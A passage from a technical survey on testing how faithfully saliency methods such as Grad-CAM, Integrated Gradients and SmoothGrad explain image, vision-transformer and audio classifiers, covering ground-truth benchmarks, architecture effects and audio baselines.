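There are other possible reasons, which nobody has tested on CNN14. The first is that Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by activations, which may keep their pattern when the model is randomized. Suppose that three channels have the activations (1, 4, 1), (0, 5, 1) and (1, 3, 0) over three positions. With learned weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the map is (0.7, 4.1, 0.8). With random weights of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, it is (0.7, 1.7, 0.4). The middle position stays brightest because every channel is most active there.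 This explains why a map might survive randomizing the final layers, which doesn't change the activations. It doesn't fully explain what happens once the convolutional layers are random too, though even random filters tend to respond more strongly to loud sounds than to quiet ones.

The task may also contribute, because many recordings of environmental sounds contain one main event, such as a dog's bark, and a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. This is Yona and Greenfeld's objection applied to sound. The explanation is less certain here because Paissan and colleagues added background noise, which gives a random network something else to respond to.

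More measurements could help distinguish between these explanations. One could compute rank correlations as well as SSIM on CNN14, using Grad-CAM maps taken before negative values are set to zero. Computing SSIM between the maps of two unrelated recordings would show how much of the score comes from smoothness alone. To test the effect of the task, one could mix two equally loud sounds and train the classifier to name only one of them. If Grad-CAM highlighted only the named sound with the trained network but both sounds with a network with random weights, its maps would depend on what the network had learned.

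## Tests where the right answer is built in

A saliency map can change with a network's weights and still mark the wrong part of the input. This error is hard to detect in an ordinary photograph because nobody knows which part the network used. Researchers can instead arrange the data or the network so that only certain regions can matter, then measure how much of the map's score falls in those regions. Many benchmarks do a similar calculation with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects, but this measures how well the map locates the object, which may not be what the network used.

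### Scores against human-drawn boxes

Two common localization scores are the pointing game and intersection over union (IoU). A map passes the pointing game if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object. IoU turns the map into a binary mask and divides the area the mask shares with the object by the total area the two cover. Suppose a dog covers 100 pixels and the map marks 20 of them, all on the head. The map passes the pointing game but has an IoU of only 0.2, even if the network recognised the dog by its head. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, criticise IoU for this reason. They also note that always pointing to the centre of the picture scores well in the pointing game.

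Both scores measure plausibility unless the network provably uses the region inside the box. Arras and colleagues point out that image classifiers have labeled empty green hills as containing sheep, and a faithful map of that prediction would mark the hills.

More images or better outlines don't remove this limit. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with detailed object outlines, but its localization score still measures agreement with the outlines. Tests on text have the same problem. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes a comparison of maps for the phrase "used to be my favorite". The preferred method was the only one to mark "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person would read the phrase that way, but the classifier may have processed it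 differently.

### Grids with blocked connections

The Grid Pointing Game replaces the box with a whole photograph. The network receives a 2 by 2 grid of photographs from different classes, and the score is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. But the network can still use evidence from the whole grid. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the network's output for the other's breed, and a faithful map would then mark both and score below 1.

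Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this possibility with a test called DiFull:

1. Pass the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately.
2. Give each photograph its own classification layers, with no connections from the other three.
3. Compute a map for the output that belongs to one photograph.

Pixels in the other photographs cannot affect this output, so any nonzero score they receive is wrong. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test can detect methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

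The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18. The extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), added five more convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152, and found the same pattern. Each test used 2,000 maps per method and photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence.

| Method | Open grid, map at the input | Open grid, map at the last convolutional layer | Blocked grid |
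|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | close to chance | slightly better, very noisy | nearly perfect |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | close to chance | about as good as Grad-CAM | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | below chance on VGG19 | good | worse than on the open grid, at the last layer |

Grad-CAM fails on the blocked grid because it averages the derivatives across the grid, a step HiResCAM leaves out. Suppose one channel has an activation of 4 on each of the two dogs and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is 1 on the connected dog and 0 on the other three photographs, so the average is 0.25. Grad-CAM gives both dogs a score of 1 (4 × 0.25) and gets a localization score of 0.5. HiResCAM correctly gives the connected dog 4 and the other dog 0.

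The other methods' high scores are less impressive than they look. A blocked connection makes the derivative exactly zero, so any map that follows derivatives back to the input passes automatically. Guided Backpropagation passes too, although it can partly reproduce the input image regardless of what the network has learned. Rao and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't check which pixels a map marks within the connected photograph.

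A good score does not guarantee that a method is faithful. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only positive contributions did well at every layer. But Rao and colleagues could add two units to the network that collect activations from the disconnected photographs and cancel each other out. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but moves nearly all of the map's attribution to photographs that don't influence those outputs.

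On the open grid, much of the gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients comes from the layer at which each is applied. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last few layers, which is easier than explaining the whole network. Blurring also narrows the gap. On VGG19, blurred Integrated Gradients maps at the input localized better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' localization scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

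This is partly because the score counts only positive values. If neighbouring pixels have values of 5 and −2 in the correct photograph and 4 and −4 in another, the localization score is 5/9, or 0.56. Averaging each pair gives 1.5 in the correct photograph and 0 in the other, which raises the score to a perfect 1. The unblurred map had the right total in each photograph, so its low localization score comes more from positive and negative values being mixed among nearby pixels than from misplaced contributions.

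### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark in which a question determines which object in a picture matters. Its 10,000 computer-generated pictures each contain 3 to 10 geometric objects on a grey surface. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct region is that sphere. It has 39,761 questions like this about a single object and 100,000 that are more complicated. Unlike deletion or retraining tests, this test changes neither the picture nor the network.

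The network was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of image positions in light of the question. It answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues measured each map's mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target. For a target of $K$ pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie on it.

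| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

These are best-case numbers, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on this benchmark. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline matters a great deal. With a black baseline, its mass and rank accuracy are both only 0.27. The table uses a baseline of the average colour of the training pictures, which is close to the grey background. Background pixels therefore score close to zero whatever the network does. This probably explains much of the 0.97 in the last column,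 but it can't explain why the map gives the target higher scores than the other objects. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would be at least 0.10 lower with its usual noise level and number of samples.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid is a disadvantage on small targets. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its rank accuracy was 0.55, about the same as the plain gradient's, but its mass accuracy was still only 0.29. The Relation Network also has several layers after the last convolution, and Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to be faithful for networks with that design.

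To check that the network really uses the object in the question, Arras and colleagues used questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at the object itself. Mass accuracies barely changed, at 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. This shows that the target must matter, but not that everything else is irrelevant. The network has to rule out other objects to find the right one, and it could use a shadow to identify a shape. A faithful map may therefore have a mass accuracy below 1.

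The ranking conflicts with the weight-randomization test, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed, and with ROAR, where Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier tests, which they say departed too far from the original model and task. Another explanation for Guided Backpropagation's results is that a new question changes which units in the network are active, so the map can change too. Explaining a different class for the same photograph leaves the activations unchanged, and the method's maps look alike in that case.

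### Birds with removable parts

In CLEVR-XAI, the task determines the correct region. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead measured what each network relied on. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and removed one part at a time to see how far the logit fell. The networks had trained on birds with missing parts, so these images weren't off-distribution. For an incomplete bird, the training target gave equal probability to every species that matched the remaining parts.

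The overall score in the table below averages three scores, which measure how well a map separates the parts that matter from those that don't, ranks the parts correctly, and distinguishes between classes. The last three columns give the rank correlation between the parts' scores in the map and their measured effects, converted from the published 0-to-1 scale. A correlation of zero means no relation.

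| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, vision transformer | Correlation, VGG16 | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

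Integrated Gradients has the most consistent overall score, but its ranking of the parts matches their effects only weakly. Grad-CAM ranks them better on two of the three networks. On the transformer, however, its maps for two different classes favoured the right parts only 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 on VGG16 means little, because retraining a network changed overall scores by up to 0.039.

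The measured effects aren't a perfect answer either, because the remaining parts may make up for the missing one. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing single parts treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Some of the low correlations could come from this simplification rather than from errors in the maps.

### Labels that force the network to use a planted feature

Planting a feature in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. One experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label, and treated the background as what a saliency map should highlight. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data. That network was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals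 alone, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

Zhou and colleagues changed the labels so that a network could not predict them accurately from the original image features. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned every label by a coin toss, and then altered part of each positively labeled image with a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most 50 percent, so one that reaches 95 percent must be using it. More generally, if each original label is kept with probability $r$, the limit without the alteration is the larger of $r$ and $1-r$.

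The correct region has to include the places where an alteration could have appeared. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, the network may recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as correct.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, of which 70 percent exceeded 95 percent accuracy. For those networks, they expected nearly all of a map's score to fall on the altered region. None of the five methods tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. The best, SHAP, put 69 percent of its score on regions that covered 40 percent of the image on average, where a random map would put 40 percent. Maps often marked a watermark's region better when the evidence was the watermark's presence than when it was its absence. As networks became more accurate during training,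 and so relied more on the alteration, the share of the score on the altered region clearly increased only for SHAP with watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the connection between birds and labels. For a nearly perfect classifier, the altered region's Shapley share of the accuracy is then at least $1.5 - r$, or 80 percent when $r$ is 0.7. SHAP matched this prediction for watermarks, but the plain gradient matched it only on images that contained a watermark. Neither method matched it for the other alterations.

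For some alterations, it may be too strict to expect the whole saliency score to fall inside the altered region. A network may detect an unusually bright patch by comparing it with its surroundings. The output can then depend on the surroundings even though they don't predict the label by themselves, much as a linear model can use uninformative features to cancel noise. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison, so the watermark results are more convincing evidence against the maps.

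### Whether the results carry over to real data

Rankings differ even between artificial tests. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI but had the highest overall score of the four methods above on FunnyBirds with VGG16. Target size is one likely reason. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that combining maps from layers of different resolution raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. Small targets therefore put coarse maps like Grad-CAM's at a disadvantage that may not matter for photographs of large objects.

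More realistic pictures don't necessarily change the result. When Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured bird parts, the networks learned to ignore these distractions and the scores stayed largely the same. This gives some reassurance that the scores don't depend on the images' artificial appearance. It is less informative about natural photographs, where the evidence for a class may be a texture or a combination of cues rather than a separate part, and they recommend testing on natural images as well.

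Zhou and colleagues propose testing a saliency map method before using it to look for unwanted clues in a model, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. The user first trains another model that has to use a known clue, then checks whether the map shows it. The planted clue should resemble the suspected one, because a method that detects watermarks may still miss a change in brightness.

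## How architecture and training change the maps

Most of the tests so far compare several methods on one network. A different activation function, a shortcut between layers or another training objective can also change the map that a given method produces, turning a smooth map into a grainy one or raising its score on a faithfulness test.

### Sharp bends and grainy gradients

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that plain gradient maps look grainy largely because ReLU has a sharp bend at zero. Suppose two neighbouring units receive −0.1 and 0.1 from almost identical parts of a picture. ReLU blocks the derivative at the first unit and passes it on in full at the second. The softplus function, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})$, rounds off the bend and approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 0.9$, its slopes at the two units are 0.48 and 0.52 instead of 0 and 1.

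To measure graininess, they compute a map's expected frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$, roughly the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. A map with 80 percent of its power at frequency 1 and 20 percent at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 2.8. If the power is split equally, it is 5.5. Mehrpanah and colleagues first replace the scores with their ranks, so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

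They trained convolutional networks that differed only in $\beta$ on four image datasets, with ten random starts each. The expected frequency of the plain gradient rose with $\beta$ on all four datasets. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$ (in the paper's units, which are useful only for comparison).

These networks were fairly weak because training stopped once they reached a set validation accuracy, which was 60 percent on Imagenette. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed this cap, the smoother networks ended up less accurate and the trend was less clear. A smoother activation function therefore seems to simplify the map partly by limiting what the network can learn.

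### The explanation gap

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred function, and Mehrpanah and colleagues treat other methods in the same way, as gradients of some smoother substitute $\tilde{f}$. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

$$G(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde{f}(x)\big\|^2\, dx.$$

For most methods nobody can write down $\tilde{f}$, so the table instead shows the absolute difference in expected frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient. It covers two networks trained on ImageNet, with the difference averaged over 1,000 images.

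| Method | Gap, ResNet-50 | Gap, ViT-B/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.041 |

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition because it is the measure's reference for faithfulness. That choice is reasonable for questions about sensitivity but not for questions about contribution. For the latter, the gap of 0.010 for Integrated Gradients does not indicate an error.

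The reported difference also doesn't measure where the highlights are. Mirroring a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so a mirrored gradient map would have a difference of zero while marking the wrong side of the picture. The difference measures how much a method smooths the gradient, which is only one way of being unfaithful. Guided Backpropagation's difference of zero on the transformer is probably trivial, because the method modifies only ReLU units and this transformer uses a smooth function called GELU instead.

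### Three reasons for a difference between networks

Grad-CAM's gap is three times as large on the ResNet as on the transformer. A difference like this between two networks can have three causes:

- The networks use different evidence, so faithful maps of them should differ.
- The method describes one network less accurately than the other.
- The metric responds to some other property of the networks or their maps.

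Checking whether networks rely on different evidence requires changing the input and measuring the effect on each network. Running several saliency methods on the same network shows how much the maps depend on the method. In tests that remove parts of the input, removing them in random order shows how each network reacts to removal regardless of which parts are removed.

The comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues includes none of these checks. Part of the Grad-CAM result may reflect grid size, since a finer grid allows higher frequencies and ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14 patches, while ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells. Grid size can't explain the result for SmoothGrad, which works on pixels. GELU's smoothness isn't a good explanation either. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same transformer with each activation function, the plain gradient's expected frequency was slightly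 lower with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248), the opposite of what their theory predicts. They conclude that the transformer architecture matters more than the activation function.

### Shortcuts, batch normalization and pooling

ResNets have shortcuts, also called residual or skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how shortcuts affect the gradients of ReLU networks with random weights. For networks that take a single number as input, they computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk. With 24 layers and no shortcuts, it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next.

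The explanation is a matter of counting paths. Suppose that each input activates half the units in every layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Of the paths open for the first input, the fraction also open for the second halves with every layer. Paths that aren't shared have independent random weights and add nothing to the correlation, so after $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is

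$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For ten layers this is about 0.001. With shortcuts, the signal can also bypass each layer on a path that is always open to both inputs, and the correlation is $(3/4)^L$, or 0.056 for ten layers. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows the decline much more, to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$. A ResNet with 100 layers then has a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also divides each block's output by ten before adding it to the shortcut.

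These results concern how a gradient changes from one input to another, which helps explain why Smilkov and colleagues saw derivatives fluctuate between nearly identical images. Graininess is variation within a single map. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that shortcuts slightly increased the fine detail of maps from trained networks, while depth made little difference. The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed only untrained networks, and they expect shattering to decrease during training.

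The two studies' findings on batch normalization are consistent, at least for networks without shortcuts. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, most units deep in such a network are either always active or always inactive, so different inputs follow the same paths. Batch normalization makes most units active for about half the inputs, which shatters the gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that batch normalization considerably increased the fine detail in gradient maps.

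Max pooling passes each derivative back to a single cell, and *Saliency strikes back* (2023) identifies it as a main source of high frequencies in gradients. Average pooling produced less high-frequency power. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar increase in high-frequency power to a trained one, so this part of the maps' graininess can't come from features the network learned. The paper recommends filtering out the high frequencies, with a cutoff chosen for each architecture.

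Such a filter makes the map less faithful by Mehrpanah and colleagues' measure. They regard the grain as a sign that the network relies on fine detail, whereas *Saliency strikes back* treats it as contamination. Both views can be partly right. The output is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours, even in an untrained network, but that sensitivity may have nothing to do with recognising the object.

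### Patches and attention

A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Many models add a class token, from which they read the prediction. In each layer, every token receives a weighted average of information from all tokens, so a patch can influence any other patch, while a convolutional filter connects only neighbours. The weights, known as attention, come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1.

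The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only derivatives with respect to pixels, so they work on a transformer without changes. Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations, so the usual adaptation leaves out the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treats each embedding dimension as a channel.

The choice of layer matters more in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. If the model reads its prediction from the class token alone, the patch tokens that leave the last layer don't affect the logit, so their derivatives are zero and the map is too. The user has to take the tokens before the last attention step. Averaging the derivatives, which is harmless in a ResNet, can also change which areas the map highlights, because patches influence the class token by different amounts.

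Other methods start from the attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights from layer to layer to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. It gives the same map for every class, and Poolpol and colleagues note that it has no theoretical justification. Gradient-weighted methods multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the class logit with respect to that weight. For example, if the class token's attention weights for three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, attention alone ranks the first patch highest. If the derivatives are −1, 4 and 0, the products are −0.5, 1.2 and 0, so only the second patch counts as evidence for the class.

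*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods by removing the 196 image patches one at a time, once starting from the least salient and once from the most salient. The score is the difference between the areas under the two curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, layer-wise relevance propagation 0.34, the gradient-weighted method AGCAM 0.37 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On a two-class set of everyday photographs, rollout trailed by much more, scoring 0.15 while the others scored 0.40 to 0.46. A likely reason is that rollout cannot distinguish classes.

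Rollout did much better than Grad-CAM in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). Lower scores are better in this table.

| Network | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Rollout through all 12 layers | 0.211 |
| Small transformer | Attention in the last layer only | 0.367 |
| Small transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.492 |
| Convolutional networks | Grad-CAM | 0.495 to 0.525 |

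The transformer's apparent advantage in explainability comes mainly from the explanation method. It seems far easier to explain than the convolutional networks when we use the method designed for each, but the advantage almost disappears when we use Grad-CAM on both. We can't make the same comparison with attention rollout, because convolutional networks have no attention weights. Grad-CAM may also describe the transformer poorly and just happen to score about the same on it as on the convolutional networks.

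Šula (2026) refined TransMM, a gradient-weighted method, in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. He trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each image patch, his method multiplies the strength of each feature by its effect on the class logit, then uses the result to strengthen or weaken the attention to that patch. Combining the features with their gradients improved pixel flipping by 2 to 11 percent and Faithfulness Correlation by 10 to 43 percent on chest X-rays, endoscopy pictures and natural images, but neither improved the maps alone.

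The larger gains may deserve less weight. Faithfulness Correlation removes random sets of input elements and correlates their total saliency with the resulting drop in the output. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 methods on ten architectures and could not distinguish this metric from noise for any combination of network and method where it is defined. It also found that no existing method was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Attention-based methods need explicit softmax weights and a class token, and Grad-CAM-type methods need a grid of features at the end of the network, but not every transformer has these.

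### A score for comparing networks

Deletion areas depend on how confident a network is and how it reacts to missing pixels, which makes them unsuitable for comparing networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, developed a score that avoids both problems:

1. Divide each picture into 16 patches. Fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch blanked out in half of the training pictures.
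2. Blank out each patch of a test picture in turn and record how far the class logit falls.
3. Add up the saliency map's scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the falls and the sums, and average it over the test pictures.

A perfect map scores 1. The score compares each map with effects measured on its own network, so two networks can use different evidence without lowering either score. It uses ranks, so it also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. As in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tuning on inputs with random gaps adapts the network to gaps without letting them reveal the class.

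On ResNet-50 with fine-tuning, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline scored 0.255, Grad-CAM 0.236 and the plain gradient 0.127. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and Integrated Gradients 0.261. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage in ordinary removal tests may therefore come from off-distribution inputs.

The differences between networks were more consistent than the differences between methods. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most also fell when the layers became wider. Removing batch normalization raised the score of every method tested. Removing the bias terms, the constants each layer adds, raised nearly all the scores further.

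Bias terms contribute to the output without belonging to any pixel. In a ReLU network without biases or batch normalization, doubling the input doubles the logit. The gradient then stays the same along the line from a black image to the input, so gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients and its scores add up to the logit.

ViT-B/16 probably scores lower because the methods describe it less accurately, rather than because of the metric. Even a version of layer-wise relevance propagation made for transformers did no better there than Integrated Gradients. The metric could in principle lower the scores, because the ranking of the 16 falls depends on tiny differences if single patches hardly affect a network. Blanking out the most damaging patch did reduce accuracy less for the transformer than for VGG-16, by 18 percentage points compared with 26. But BagNet-33, a network that adds up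 evidence from small areas of the picture, lost only 13 points and had by far the highest score, 0.797, so small effects alone don't lead to a low score.

BagNet's score also partly reflects the test's design, because giving each region one number suits a network that adds up evidence from separate regions. Like *FunnyBirds*, the test removes only one region at a time, so it misses evidence that another region duplicates. Hesse and colleagues found that networks with better maps tended to be less accurate. For example, BagNet-33 classified 68 percent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 83 percent for ViT-B/16.

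### Pruning and adversarial training

Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, conclude that pruning, which removes weights from a network, makes the maps of traffic-sign classifiers sparser and more faithful. They pruned 10 to 20 percent of the weights of VGG-16, before or after training, and measured the Gini index of plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps. The table shows the range of changes compared with ordinary training.

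| Training | American signs (LISA) | German signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned before training | −0.25 to −0.04 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Pruned after training | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| Adversarial | −0.05 to −0.03 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Pruning left the maps about as sparse as before or made them less sparse. Suwal and colleagues acknowledge this, but say the maps look clearer and more focused on the outlines of the signs. The maps may be easier to read, but the Gini index doesn't measure that.

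The results for adversarial training are also weaker than those of Chalasani and colleagues, who found Gini gains of 0.06 or more. Suwal and colleagues suggest that low image resolution explains the difference. That explanation is doubtful, because Chalasani and colleagues got their gains on images only 28 or 32 pixels wide.

Suwal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, removing the most salient pixels first. On the American signs, accuracy generally fell faster for pruned networks than for the unpruned one. On the German signs, the accuracy curves for pruned and unpruned networks largely overlapped.

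Even the result on American signs doesn't show that the maps became more faithful, because a pruned network may lose more accuracy whichever pixels are removed. Suppose that removing random pixels lowers accuracy by 10 points in an ordinary network and 30 in a pruned one, while removing the most salient pixels lowers it by 25 and 40. The pruned network's curve is steeper, but removing salient pixels lowers its accuracy by only 10 points more than removing random ones, compared with 15 for the ordinary network. Suwal and colleagues report no results for random removal, so their study can't distinguish better maps from a more fragile network. Similarly, the nearly flat curve of their ordinary ResNet could mean a poor map or a robust network.

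### Same network, different objective

In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond (2026) held the architecture fixed and varied the pretraining task. They pretrained one copy of ViT-B/16 to classify birds and another to caption the same pictures, then trained both as bird classifiers. Both reached about 85 percent accuracy. They computed gradient-weighted attention maps, removed patches in both orders and measured the area under the class-probability curve.

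| First training objective | Most salient first (lower is better) | Least salient first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.176 | 0.772 | 0.595 |
| Captions | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.572 |

They interpret the faster fall in the first column as a sign that the map agrees more closely with what the network uses. But the caption-trained network also lost confidence faster when the least salient patches were removed first, which suggests that it is more sensitive to any removal. The difference between the two removal orders partly corrects for this, and it slightly favours the network trained only on classification. On a second dataset, of cats and dogs, the difference favours the caption-trained network, at 0.445 compared with 0.400. The removal tests therefore don't settle which network has the more faithful maps.

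The background also receives a smaller share of the score in the caption-trained network's maps, 61 percent compared with 69. The network may rely less on the background, as Kibria and Lafond suggest, or the method may represent that reliance differently. Removing the background from the pictures and comparing how far each network's confidence falls would test this without a saliency map.

Training only the final layers differently can change the maps. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained new classification layers on top of identical pretrained networks. Training these layers with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, made the maps much more specific to the chosen class than training them with the usual softmax cross-entropy.

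Softmax training does not constrain the function shared by all logits, which adds the same pattern to every class's map. Training on separate yes-or-no questions does constrain it, which is a likely reason for the advantage. If so, explaining the difference between two logits should remove much of the advantage, because the subtraction cancels the shared function. If the advantage remains, the new layers probably use different features of the same underlying network.

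## Tests on audio classifiers

Many audio classifiers are image networks that take a spectrogram as input, so saliency methods designed for photographs run on them unchanged. But it is less clear what it means to remove a cell from a spectrogram than a pixel from a photograph, because a cell isn't a small piece of an object.

### Overlapping sounds and unlike axes

No mask can separate two sounds that share a cell of the spectrogram, however faithful the saliency map behind it. Sounds add together, so when a dog barks over music, one cell can contain energy from both. If a quarter of a cell's energy comes from the bark and the rest from the music, turning the cell down to a quarter leaves the right amount of energy for the bark, but three quarters of what remains is still music. This problem is less common in photographs, where a near object hides whatever is behind it and most pixels therefore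 belong to one object.

The two axes of a spectrogram also mean different things. Moving a bark to the right only makes it happen later, but moving it up raises its pitch and may turn it into another sound. One sound can occupy several separate regions. A sung note has energy at its fundamental frequency and at multiples of it, such as 200, 400 and 600 hertz, with little in between. A faithful map of the note may therefore be a stack of thin stripes, and a compactness score would penalise it for being scattered. Grad-CAM would probably fill in the gaps because it enlarges a coarse grid.

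Some networks take the waveform itself, a series of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. A map of the waveform can show when something mattered but not at which frequency. To show frequency as well, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), placed an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a spectrogram back into a waveform, in front of the network. The chain rule then carries the derivatives back to the spectrogram's cells.

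### Silence as a baseline

A baseline of zeros represents silence in a waveform, but usually not in a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a classifier takes a spectrogram in decibels, with an energy of 1 at 0 decibels, an energy of 0.01 at −20, and silence recorded as −100. One cell is at −20, and the output rises by 0.01 for each decibel in that cell. With silence as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the cell a score of 0.8, because its level is 80 decibels above silence. With a baseline of zeros, the score is −0.2, because 0 decibels is louder than the cell's level. If the software also subtracts an average from the spectrogram, zero represents average loudness.

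Shen and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting from a silent waveform and converting it in the same way as the recordings. Dumpis and Virtanen (2026), in *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, computed the map on the waveform, which their classifier converts to a log-mel spectrogram. The path from baseline to input therefore consists of copies of the recording at increasing volume. They used 50 steps, and if these are evenly spaced, the quietest copy has a fiftieth of the original amplitude. That is only 34 decibels lower, so the sum can miss changes in the output that happen closer to silence. Checking whether the scores add up to the total change in output between baseline and input would reveal such an error.

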